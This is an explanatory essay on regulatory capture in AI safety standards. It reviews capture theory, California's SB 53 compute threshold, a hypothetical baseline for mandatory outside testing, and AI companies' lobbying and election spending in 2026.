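# Industry Influence on AI Safety Standards and the Early Detection of Regulatory Capture

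## What regulatory capture is and where AI safety standards are made

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own efforts, repeatedly turns rules away from the public interest and towards its own. Scholars developed the idea by studying railways, airlines and banks. It applies equally to AI safety standards, which are the laws, codes, technical norms and tests that determine how safe an AI model must be or how its developer must show that it is safe. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, help make many of these standards.

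California enacted one such standard, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires developers of "frontier models" to publish a report on each one and to notify the state of serious incidents. Its reach therefore depends on what counts as a frontier model. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations of training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported the bill and called that number a starting point. On 4 December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier. His remarks appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. His figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong,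 and so does the statutory count.

The law therefore missed part of the frontier it was meant to cover, and outsiders could not have noticed because they had been overestimating Anthropic's computing use. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition, and it must consider industry's views. Anthropic knows its own computing use, backed the original rule and can now advise on the revision, so it is well placed to influence the revision in its own favour. Yet it has argued since June for a threshold ten times lower, and McCandlish expects that change to burden Anthropic more than most other developers. Whether this counts as capture depends on how strictly one defines the term.

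### What counts as capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture strictly, as a result or process in which regulation, "in law or application", repeatedly moves from serving the public to serving the regulated firms, "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

Because the definition requires repetition, a single favourable decision does not count as capture. The phrase "in law or application" covers enforcement, since an industry can also capture a strict statute by ensuring that nobody applies it. To show that regulation was directed away from the public interest, whoever alleges capture has to state what that interest required, specifically enough that an opponent could show the claim to be wrong. Most accusations fail on the requirement of intent and action. Firms may benefit from a rule because officials made a mistake, or because a rule that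 serves the public also happens to suit them. Motive proves little because almost every regulated firm has one. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases, but defend it on the ground that false diagnoses are far more common. That trade-off is harder to accept for anyone protecting a safety standard, where a missed case may do more harm than a false diagnosis.

By this definition, Anthropic's part in SB 53 is not capture. It concerns one rule, nothing suggests that the company picked the number to escape that rule, and the company has publicly asked for a tighter one. There was still an opportunity for capture, because the state had tied the law's scope to a quantity that developers usually keep secret.

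### From Stigler to the case studies

Suspicion of regulators is much older than the theory of regulatory capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become US attorney general, advised a railroad president in a letter not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the railroads could make good use of the commission that enforced it. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which later writers quoted as proof of capture, proves only that one interested observer expected it.

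The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that, as a general rule, an industry acquires regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, credit him with discrediting the belief that regulation exists only to correct market failures, and note that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in Stigler's article. Stigler's classic examples were state weight limits for trucks and occupational licensing. In both, he thought, established interests had gained the state's power and used it against competitors.

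The weak point in Stigler's work was his method, which told researchers to find out who gained from a rule and infer its purpose from the gain. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will always find some. Sam Peltzman in 1976 and Gary Becker in 1983 built on Stigler's model, allowing for several interest groups competing over the same policy. A ProMarket essay written for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article lists five core weaknesses, the first of which is that he "overclaims". The case studies in Carpenter and Moss's volume, on agencies from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Transportation, showed industry influence that was partial and often held in check, so the editors grade capture from weak to strong instead of as present or absent.

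### Four kinds of capture

Corrosive capture weakens, delays or prevents rules. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two US bank regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the national banks and federal thrifts they supervised. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed in 2003 to override more state law. According to Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the agency received more than 2,700 comment letters and kept the core of its plan, even though the vast majority of the letters that were not form letters opposed it. Kwak still does not call financial deregulation proven capture. There were respectable arguments at the time that it would make credit cheaper, and a bad outcome does not show that the policy was indefensible when officials chose it.

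Stigler's concern was entry-barrier capture, in which an industry shapes rules so that they burden rivals or newcomers more than established companies. The standard example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline market. In 1975 a Justice Department official told a Senate subcommittee that regulators like the board had generally used their discretion to favour the firms they supervised. Carpenter and Moss think this is probably the American case closest to full proof, but even here they call the evidence that the airlines' own efforts caused the outcome "elusive". An uneven burden alone does not prove capture. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports Peltzman's observation that drug-approval requirements and the bank-safety rules of 2010 both fall hardest on small firms, though both may do good on balance. SB 53, by contrast,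 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

In cultural capture, regulators come to see the world as the industry does, without any bargain. Kwak traces this to people's tendency to adopt views more readily from those they consider part of their own group, those they think have higher status, and those they know socially. He describes a 2010 visit to a bank by staff who were setting up a new US consumer protection bureau for finance. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, but who worked for the bank's regular regulator. The regulator's employee replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak concedes that cultural capture will usually be impossible to prove, because people always have several reasons for their beliefs. Despite this difficulty, Carpenter and Moss want evidence that firms set out to shape prevailing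 opinion for their own ends.

The fourth kind is information capture, which Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, defines as control that a party gains by overwhelming a regulator with material. Her main case is the US Environmental Protection Agency's rules on pollution and toxic substances. The agency must by law consider everything it receives, so a well-funded participant can keep sending comments, memoranda and petitions until overstretched staff give way and public-interest groups can no longer afford to take part. This can happen even to officials of perfect integrity. Wagner adds that it can happen without anyone trying to manipulate the process. Carpenter and Moss would not count such cases as capture because they require intent, but the unplanned overload still skews the rule, and an agency can fix it without accusing anyone.

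AI regulators more often have the opposite problem of getting too little information from the only party that has it. A company that supplies information selectively gains much the same control as one that supplies too much, so both practices belong under the same name.

### Five places where the standards are made

**Legislation.** Elected legislators decide, and companies supply testimony, proposed wording and claims about what is technically feasible. California's SB 53 changed considerably before it passed. An analysis by a state Assembly committee lists amendments that merged "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, exempted several kinds of risk, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Most of these amendments narrowed the bill, though the list doesn't show who asked for them. As enacted, SB 53 also lets developers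 redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets or security, provided that they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the full version for five years.

A **code of practice** spells out how to comply with a broader law. For the EU's AI Act, working groups and their chairs drafted one under the AI Office, the body that supervises general-purpose models. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024) lists what developers might promise in such a code, which also shows what they can withhold: the computing power used in training, scores on individual benchmarks, the methods used to draw out a model's abilities, and the staff hours spent on testing. Companies can comment on a draft and, because signing is voluntary, can decline to sign the final code.

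Technical committees at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its European counterpart CEN write the detailed standards. Experts nominated through national organisations agree on the text, largely by consensus, and an agreement between ISO and CEN lets work pass from one to the other. Companies contribute mainly by sending engineers who have the time to attend meetings, draft clauses and propose test methods. A company can also choose not to send its best testers and to keep their methods private.

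**Safety institutes** are government bodies that test models and develop methods for judging their safety. They include the UK's institute and its US counterpart in the Commerce Department, which began as the AI Safety Institute and has since been renamed. Officials choose the tests, but the company chooses what access to give them, which can affect the result. Paskov and colleagues explain that safety filters can stop an evaluator from seeing the full range of a model's abilities, so a test of the version that customers use may find less than a test of the unfiltered one. When they wrote, only the EU could compel evaluations, and institutes elsewhere needed the company's consent.

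**Private evaluators and company frameworks.** The company has most control here. Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. It may also invite outside evaluators and set their terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company. METR, a non-profit evaluator, could state its main conclusions freely and had secured the right to disclose that material had been redacted. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the conclusions for themselves.

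### Why regulators need the companies

A regulator that kept its distance from companies to avoid capture would soon lack information, because the companies have the models and the training records. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training, and noted that laboratories rarely share such data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that outsiders cannot currently see what happens inside these labs, and promises to embed evaluators from several outside organisations.

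A public body also can't easily build its own version of what it wants to inspect. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Paskov and colleagues warned that a public taskforce on evaluation standards might fail to match industry salaries for experts, and that rules against hiring people with industry ties would further shrink the pool of candidates.

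Meetings, shared data and joint testing are therefore part of competent regulation, and an investigator who counts them as capture will find it everywhere. Agreement between a regulator and a company is no better a sign, because the regulator may adopt the company's proposal on its merits. California would be foolish to reject a lower threshold merely because Anthropic suggested it. The useful evidence is what the companies asked for, what they withheld, and whether the rule repeatedly changed in their favour at the public's expense.

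### Why the early years matter

Definitions and test methods that companies write for their own use can become legal requirements, and a weak definition in one law can spread to the next. Frontier AI companies first wrote safety frameworks as voluntary policies, and in 2024 sixteen companies promised to set risk thresholds and assess whether their models had crossed them. SB 53 then made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into enforceable accountability. The statute also requires developers to explain how they incorporate international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", and it directs the Department of Technology to align its definitions with any that federal law adopts, so far as these fit the statute's purpose.

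Reversing it is slower, because the Department of Technology can only recommend a new threshold and the legislature has to enact it. By then companies have built their compliance around the old one, and they may prefer to keep it. When the US workplace safety agency limited cotton dust in textile mills, the large firms stopped asking for changes once they had paid to comply. The economist W. Kip Viscusi took their silence as a sign that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the many veto points in American lawmaking or public support would explain it equally well. The dispute hardly matters for early detection, since the rule stays in place under any of these explanations.

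SB 53 requires annual review, which makes mistakes easier to correct. Paskov and colleagues warn that benchmarks lose their value as the answers leak into training data, which is a good reason not to fix test methods too firmly while the science is young. But reviewers can correct only the problems they can see. The gap in California's threshold was exposed only when a company volunteered the figures, fourteen months after the threshold became law.

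## Deciding in advance what would prove capture

Critics should write down what would count as regulatory capture before they know the outcome, including the results that would clear the company. Otherwise, they can interpret opposite outcomes as signs of capture. For example, if California lowers the computing threshold in SB 53, a critic can say that Anthropic got the rule it asked for, and if the state keeps the threshold, the critic can say that most of the company's recent models stay outside the law.

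### What an accuser has to show

Carpenter and Moss derive from their definition of capture three things an investigator must show: what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry, and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. In practice, the investigator must also rule out other causes. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, complains that generations of researchers have found agencies' decisions correlated with the industry's wishes, but that few could show the correlation was due to capture. The correlation might equally have come from ordinary political representation, or from a policy that happened to suit both the industry and the public.

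The account of the public interest is the baseline, but Carpenter and Moss do not say where it should come from. Some people would look to the repeated choices of democratic majorities, and others to the calculations of welfare economics. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter offers a more workable source: statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. The investigator then asks whether the agency carried out the statute's purpose, a question courts already handle. This suits an agency applying a settled law, but it is much less useful when companies helped shape the law itself, and many AI rules are still being shaped. In those cases the investigator has to rely on the purpose that a bill's sponsors stated when they introduced it, or on an independent estimate of benefits and costs.

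Showing that policy moved is hard. Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, notes that scholars have no accepted unit for bias, so nobody can say whether one slightly weakened rule or one skipped inspection is enough to count as capture. Carpenter and Moss require repetition, which rules out a single case, but they don't specify how many cases are needed. Coglianese also asks what counts as a benefit to industry. If lobbying cuts the cost of a new rule from tens of billions of dollars to a few billion, the companies are better off than if they had kept quiet but worse off than with no rule. And if the original version would have imposed costs far out of proportion to its benefits, the public may have lost nothing. A baseline therefore has to describe the rule that would best serve the public interest, taking costs into account, and not the strictest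 rule anyone proposed.

Coglianese distinguishes industry lobbying, which anyone can observe, from influence, which means that officials did something they would not otherwise have done. To show influence, an investigator has to estimate what the officials would have done if left alone. Carpenter and Moss accept that nobody can run a randomised experiment on a legislature, but they expect people who allege capture to admit which evidence is missing. They compare the usual accusation to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard a father and son quarrelling a few days before the father's death. The quarrel gives detectives a reason to look at the son, but no court would convict him on that evidence alone.

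Laziness, short-sightedness and incompetence can also produce rules that favour somebody. Elections matter too, because voters who choose a pro-business government may get lenient inspectors without any capture. *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of Moss and Carpenter's volume, describes a study of US mine-safety enforcement by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, who found that political appointees measurably changed how regulators acted, in addition to the industry's influence.

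The best model for handling rival causes is Schneiberg and Bartley's study of when American states began to regulate fire-insurance rates between 1906 and 1930. Capture theory predicts that regulation would follow the insurers' interest in controlling their market, but it did not simply do so. States were more likely to regulate where farmers and small businesses could challenge the big companies politically, and where courts and professions had endorsed regulation. The comparison was informative because the explanations made different predictions, so the records could provide evidence against one of them.

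Some scholars would accept less proof. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, would presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts health, safety and environmental policies that the regulated firms proposed. Yackee (2014), in *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking*, argues that influence is necessary for capture but not sufficient, and looks for outside control of an agency's decisions. She applied this test to rules from the US Department of Transportation. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's volume, objects that she inferred control from businesses' heavy involvement and consistent influence without saying what the public good required. Her data could not show whether businesses had captured the department or persuaded it on the merits.

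Shapiro's presumption has the same weakness, but it would catch more cases early, and an agency can rebut it by giving its reasons. If regulators adopt one company proposal after another unchanged, an investigator has fair grounds to open an inquiry into an AI safety standard, but still needs the full test to announce a finding of capture.

### How much capture is too much

Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong when it is not. Their closing chapter puts this as simple arithmetic. Let B be the benefits of a rule, K its costs and C the loss that capture causes, whether through lower benefits or higher costs. Let η (the Greek letter eta) be the smallest net benefit that would make the rule worth choosing over something else. The rule is worth having without capture if B − K is at least η. Capture is strong when

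B − K − C < η

and the dividing line therefore lies at C = B − K − η.

In a hypothetical example, a rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 60. Any positive net benefit is good enough, so η is 0 and the cutoff is 40. If the public loses 25 to capture, the rule still has a net benefit of 15 and the capture is weak. If the public loses 50, the rule does net harm of 10 and the capture is strong. If officials could use the same effort on another measure worth 20, η would be 20 and the cutoff would fall to 20. The loss of 25 would then count as strong capture, even though the companies had done nothing different.

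The classification therefore depends on how good the rule was before capture. If a rule has benefits of 500 and costs of 60, companies could destroy 300 of its value and the capture would still be weak at η = 0. If its benefits were 65 and its costs the same, a loss of 6 would make the capture strong. Moss and Carpenter make this point by distinguishing strong capture from pervasive capture, though they expect the two usually to go together. In practice, C measures how much value could be recovered, and the cutoff indicates whether to repair the rule or abandon it. Abandoning it need not mean deregulation. After the scandal over the drug Mediator, for example, France replaced its medicines regulator with a new one.

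The formula fails when companies prevent a rule from being made. Suppose they block a proposal that would have brought benefits of 100 at a cost of 60. With no rule in force, B, K and C are all zero. Zero is not below an η of 0, so the case doesn't count as strong capture, even though the public has lost a net benefit of 40. Setting η at 20 produces the opposite error. Zero is below 20, so every subject that nobody has thought of regulating would count as strongly captured. The usual advice for strong capture, to fix the problem or remove the regulation, also makes no sense when there is no regulation to remove. For a blocked rule, the investigator has to estimate the net benefit the rule would have brought and record that as the loss.

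Nobody can estimate these variables precisely for AI safety, because much of B is the value of avoiding rare disasters, and experts disagree widely about how likely those are. The inequality is still useful for identifying what people disagree about. Two critics may agree that companies weakened a testing rule but disagree about whether to scrap it, because one of them thinks the rule had little value even before it was weakened.

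### A wrong diagnosis from 1927

In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, the new licensing body for American radio stations, decided not to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasting. Later writers made this a standard example of capture, reasoning that existing stations feared competition and a narrow band kept newcomers out, so the stations must have got their way with the commission. Moss and Lackow (2008), in *Rethinking the Role of History in Law & Economics*, searched the historical record for evidence against this account as well as for it. They found that broadcasters had opposed a wider band, but every other major interest group had publicly opposed it too, and the broadcasters disagreed among themselves at the commission's hearings.

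Moss and Decker (2014) reexamined the case in *Capturing History*. According to Wallach's review, engineers worried that new channels would cause interference, and amateurs did not want commercial stations to take more of the usable spectrum. Manufacturers feared that stations would move to wavelengths their receivers could not pick up, as another ProMarket essay explains. Broadcasters, the supposed captors, gave some of the strongest support for a wider band. The economist Thomas Hazlett, who had championed the capture account, had relied heavily on a single source, *Radio Broadcast*. Moss and Carpenter now put the evidence for capture in this episode at "essentially zero".

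The reasoning was circular. Existing stations gained from the narrow band, so historians who followed Stigler's method inferred that the stations had arranged it, and the case was then cited as support for Stigler. Moss and Decker reply that an inference drawn from a theory cannot also be evidence for it. Writing down a prediction beforehand would have exposed the problem. If the stations had captured the commission, they should have jointly opposed a wider band while other groups pressed for one, but this pattern did not appear in the hearings.

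This correction is limited because public statements do not reveal what station owners said in private. It also does not address another version of the capture claim. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, blames the Radio Act of 1927, the statute behind the licensing system, on an alliance between politicians led by Herbert Hoover and large station owners who wanted barriers to entry. Evidence about the width of the band cannot settle who shaped the statute. Likewise, an investigator who clears a legislature of capture over the scope of an AI law has not cleared the agency that later writes the test methods.

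### When honest regulators appear to favour the industry

Regulators who know much less than the companies will often end up close to the companies' position, even if nobody has done anything improper. McCarty (2014), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, examines this problem through the reforms that followed the financial crisis of 2007. Some reformers wanted to break up the large banks, and opponents wanted the government to keep out. Congress took a middle course with the Dodd-Frank Act, which left the industry's basic structure alone but gave regulators more power to monitor it. That approach depends on regulators' ability to understand the industry.

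McCarty worked out the consequences in a later model, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). A legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. Only the firm knows much about what different policies would do, and the agency can learn about them only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. The more complex the subject, the closer the outcome is to what the firm prefers. The firm will do less to regulate itself if it expects a tougher agency to use that work against it. As Wallach explains, a legislature in McCarty's analysis may even prefer an agency that sympathises with the industry. Moss and Carpenter add that an outcome that favours the firm can still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

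If McCarty is right, an AI safety institute that depends on developers for access and explanations will tend to side with them, so its agreement with them is weak evidence of capture. Wallach doubts two of the assumptions behind the earlier version of the argument: that anyone who spends enough can find out what a policy will do, and that firms fully understand the harm they may cause to society. Both assumptions look doubtful for frontier AI, where developers are still working out what their own models can do. Complexity also doesn't necessarily prevent effective regulation. Moss and Carpenter cite American drug regulation as a case where the information that regulation produces outweighs the problem of complexity.

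*Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) suggests that banks may also capture regulators through complex arguments. In its model, banks search for arguments against regulation. A bad bank, the kind that a regulator would want to control more strictly, has more trouble finding them. But sophistication helps any bank, good or bad, to come up with arguments too complex for the regulator to follow.

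In both models, an outsider may see an agency that keeps agreeing with the firms it oversees. To tell the models apart, the investigator has to look at how the agency came to depend on the industry. Depending on a developer that simply knows more is not capture, but it may be if the developer withheld a simpler explanation or supplied needlessly difficult material, or if officials stopped using an independent source that was available to them.

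### Objections to the test

Wallach thinks the public interest is too contested to support a test of this kind. He calls Carpenter and Moss's definition "exceptionally demanding", and worries more about people who use the word "capture" without meeting it. In his view, an accusation of capture spares the accuser from explaining why a policy is bad, since anyone who defends the policy can be dismissed as a tool of the industry. He would rather critics argue about policies on their merits.

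He is right about how people often use the word. But a written baseline makes the accuser do what he asks, because it states what the rule should have achieved and gives others something specific to dispute. Coglianese also accepts that people differ over where policy should be set, but adds that this does not mean anything goes. Part of the objection still holds, because two honest investigators may start from different baselines and reach different verdicts on the same rule. They should then publish both, since readers need to know if a finding of capture depends on a value judgement they do not share.

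Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, objects to how the word "capture" is used. She applies it to any extremely close relationship between regulator and industry, and argues that calling such relationships captured condemns them before anyone has looked at the results. Her example is the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air-safety regulator. Since 1975 it has waived sanctions for airlines and staff who report safety problems, with narrow exceptions such as criminal behaviour. In 2001 it also promised not to release the reports under freedom-of-information law. The programmes produced about 900,000 reports, and congressional auditors said such information could not be found in any other way, though a cynic would say the terms were exactly what the airlines wanted. Fatal accidents have become far rarer since the 1960s, although Reiss does not claim that the reporting caused this.

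The same agency also provides an example of the opposite. In 2007 it emerged that many Southwest Airlines planes had been flying in breach of a mandatory safety directive, some of them with fatigue cracks. An inspector had apparently raised the alarm as early as 2003, but nothing happened because the agency's principal maintenance inspector was close to the airline's senior managers. Agency staff even warned the airline of coming inspections. Then in 2011 part of a Southwest plane's fuselage tore open in flight. The evidence pointed to an honest mistake, though it looked like a relapse. The agency, the airline and the manufacturer had all believed that this part could not fail in that way. The agency ordered inspections immediately.

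Reiss concludes that capture and useful cooperation differ only in degree or in outcome, but her own cases suggest a sharper distinction. The reporting programmes gave airlines something they wanted, but nothing indicates that the programmes moved policy away from safety. In the years before 2007, the agency stopped applying its own directive to one airline, and an investigator could have learned this from the ignored warning long before the scandal. The agency was close to the airlines in both cases, so her objection applies to those who treat closeness as proof of capture, which Carpenter and Moss do not. Her objection is still a good reason to avoid the word "capture" until late in an inquiry, because officials who fear the accusation may stop talking to the companies whose information they need.

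The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner would retire the term "regulatory capture". *The Concept of Regulatory Capture* (Posner, 2014) reserves it for cases in which firms have "made war on the regulatory agency and won the war", and excludes laws that the legislature meant to serve an industry. The term suited the older agencies that each governed one industry and could shelter it from competition. Since the 1970s, he argues, regulation has shifted to agencies that cover many industries, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, and firms mostly try to make the rules cheaper to follow instead of seizing control of the agencies. Moss and Carpenter agree with this history but keep the term, because they count weakening rules as capture too.

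AI safety institutes and frontier-model laws deal with a few companies in a single industry, which makes them more like the agencies that Posner thought the word "capture" described. But if companies persuade a legislature to write a weak AI law, Posner's narrower definition would exclude it, while Carpenter and Moss might call it capture. They do, though, consider deregulation by elected bodies less likely to be capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters have had a chance to approve it. An investigator should therefore say at the start which definition they are using.

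### A baseline for mandatory outside testing

Suppose a legislature plans to require outside testing of frontier AI models before release, with the stated purpose of finding catastrophic risks in time to prevent them. The investigator drafts the baseline before reading the companies' submissions. The baseline should follow from the stated purpose, allow for cost, and give a range where reasonable people could choose differently. The details below are invented for illustration.

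| Part of the rule | Baseline | What to expect under corrosive capture | What to expect under entry-barrier capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any model that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, whoever makes it | A definition that leaves out the large companies' next models | A definition that sweeps in small developers whose models pose little risk |
| Evaluator | The regulator assigns one from an open list | Each company picks and pays its own | Very few evaluators qualify, and the large companies have already booked them |
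| Access | Versions with and without safety filters | Only the version that customers will use | Every developer must own costly secure facilities that the large companies already have |
| Time for testing | Four to eight weeks | A few days, or testing after release | Long queues, with priority for companies that have been through the process before |
| After a bad result | The regulator can delay release | The company need only consider the findings | Newcomers must wait, while models already on sale keep their approval |
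| Start date | Within a year of the law's passage | Repeated postponement, or no rule at all | An early start for newcomers and a long transition for established companies |

The ranges keep the investigator from treating every concession as a defeat. If the draft allows eight weeks for testing and the final law allows five, the companies may have won something, but an honest legislature could still have chosen five. The start date is included in case the rule never arrives. Without one, the investigator could not say when the delay itself needs explaining.

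The predictions in the last two columns often contradict each other. Corrosive capture makes the rule cheaper for large companies to follow, while entry-barrier capture keeps it expensive for their rivals or makes it more so. An investigator who suspects one type should say which in advance, because otherwise either a looser or a stricter rule could be treated as proof. A company may also seek both at once, for instance through a light regime for established developers and a heavy one for everybody else. The document should include this third prediction from the start.

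Several findings would count against both kinds of capture. The large companies might have opposed the changes, or split over them as the broadcasters did in 1927. Independent researchers with no industry funding might have asked for the same changes first, for sound reasons. The final rule might burden the largest developers most and still give evaluators the access and time they need. Some apparent signs of capture may also have innocent explanations. A shortage of qualified evaluators would produce long queues without anyone intending it, and a legislature that postponed many unrelated laws in the same session probably did not postpone this one to benefit the companies.

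Even a clear departure from the baseline shows only that policy changed. The investigator also needs evidence that the companies sought the change and that officials would otherwise have acted differently. When setting the baseline, the investigator can specify what would help show this, such as a dated company request that came before the change, or an earlier draft in which officials had chosen the stricter version.

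The investigator should also say in advance when the rule would stop being worth having. Evaluators chosen by the companies might still catch some dangerous models. Moss and Carpenter would call that weak capture, because the rule would still do more good than harm. If the tests caught almost nothing and the public took a pass as proof of safety, the rule could do more harm than good. The investigator might therefore decide that a rule is not worth having if it both denies evaluators the unfiltered model and gives the regulator no power to delay release.

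Finally, the investigator dates the document, gives a copy to someone outside the inquiry, and records every later change and the reason for it. Some changes will be justified, because a baseline drafted by outsiders can be wrong about what is technically possible. If a developer says that four weeks of testing is unworkable, the claim may be true, and McCarty's argument suggests that the developer may be the only party able to know. The investigator should ask an evaluator who has run similar tests to confirm the claim. If nobody can confirm it, the investigator should keep the original figure in the baseline and note the developer's objection beside it.

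## Recording how AI companies lobby and what they spend

With a dated baseline, the investigator can start collecting evidence of what the companies did. Lobbying is a sensible place to begin, because capture by definition involves action by the industry, and US law requires companies to report some of their lobbying every quarter. But the reports do not include what a company asked for or whether it got it, so the investigator has to find that elsewhere.

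### Two lists of the routes of influence

Two research teams have tried to list the ways AI companies influence policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen named advocacy, ten named the capture of academic research, and nine named information management. Cultural capture through the industry's status and capture of the media were each named by seven. The experts worried mostly that capture would leave the US with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals.

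These numbers show how many experts mentioned each channel. They don't measure how often companies used it or whether it worked. The interviews also took place before SB 53 and before the AI industry put large sums into elections. Still, the ranking is a useful warning that official filings can miss influence, since a company can set an agenda or impress an official without reporting any spending.

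*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives a much longer list of 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news stories, and the team drew up the list from those meetings and earlier research. The team then labelled 100 news articles and found 249 instances of the mechanisms.

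The team drew 25 articles at random from a hundred that the experts had collected. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The first period also included the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. This gap must come from how people chose the articles and what reporters thought worth covering, rather than from how much companies lobbied. Wire services, for example, rarely report private lobbying unless somebody leaks it.

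The labelling was also difficult. Two people read each article separately, and before they compared notes they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped any label they could not agree on. This is a reasonable procedure, but a different pair of readers might well have reached a total other than 249.

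Birhane and colleagues state that they do not seek to quantify the extent of capture and that their results cannot link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. Most of the 249 instances would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because nobody compared the resulting rules with what the public interest required. The list includes, for example, hyping a technology and complaining in public about unfair rules. It is best used to check that an inquiry has not overlooked a route of influence.

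### What the official filings show and leave out

In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act requires companies with their own lobbyists to file a report within about three weeks of the end of each quarter. The report gives total spending to the nearest $10,000, the lobbyists' names, the bills and subjects they worked on, and the chambers or agencies they contacted. Outside lobbying firms file separately and report what each client paid them. A company's own total should already include those payments, so adding the two together counts them twice.

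A company does not have to state in its lobbying report which side of a bill it took, which officials its lobbyists met, or how it divided the money between subjects. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 lobbying on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues. A reader cannot tell from this how much went on safety standards, or whether the company wanted them stricter or looser. An investigator has to look for the company's position in letters, testimony and public statements.

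The federal filings leave out much activity. Employees who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying need not register. Testimony to a committee and written comments on a proposed rule do not count as lobbying contacts, though both are public and easy to find. Lobbying of state governments is recorded in separate state databases. However, a company may calculate its federal total under the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes state lobbying and appeals to the public. The form shows which method the company used, and the investigator should record it beside the amount.

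The EU's transparency register covers the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. Companies declare their lobbying costs once a year, in broad bands, and the register does not break the costs down by law, so a burst of lobbying on one article of the AI Act cannot be identified from the annual figure. The published lists of meetings are more useful because they include dates and subjects. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) reports a Financial Times analysis of spending and meetings, which found that Google, Apple and Amazon each had more meetings with Commission and Parliament officials than any single European company. The system mostly does not cover meetings with national governments, which also vote on EU law.

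Election filings are the third source. American super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money if they do not coordinate with candidates. They must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, but a donor may be a non-profit that keeps its own funders private. Spending can also be hard to trace. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed the commission's records for The Intercept. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises that analysis, reports that the largest AI network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke the disclosure rules.

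Federal records also don't cover state elections, which are important when states are writing the AI laws. CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) found that technology interests supplied at least 20% of all contributions to outside groups spending on California's legislative races. Total spending on those races had passed $128 million by 29 October, compared with $74.2 million in 2022. The donors included Uber and a cryptocurrency billionaire, so not all of the technology money was about AI.

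### What the companies spent in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the government watchdog POGO. Spending by the older technology companies changed much less. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), up from $5.8 million a year earlier.

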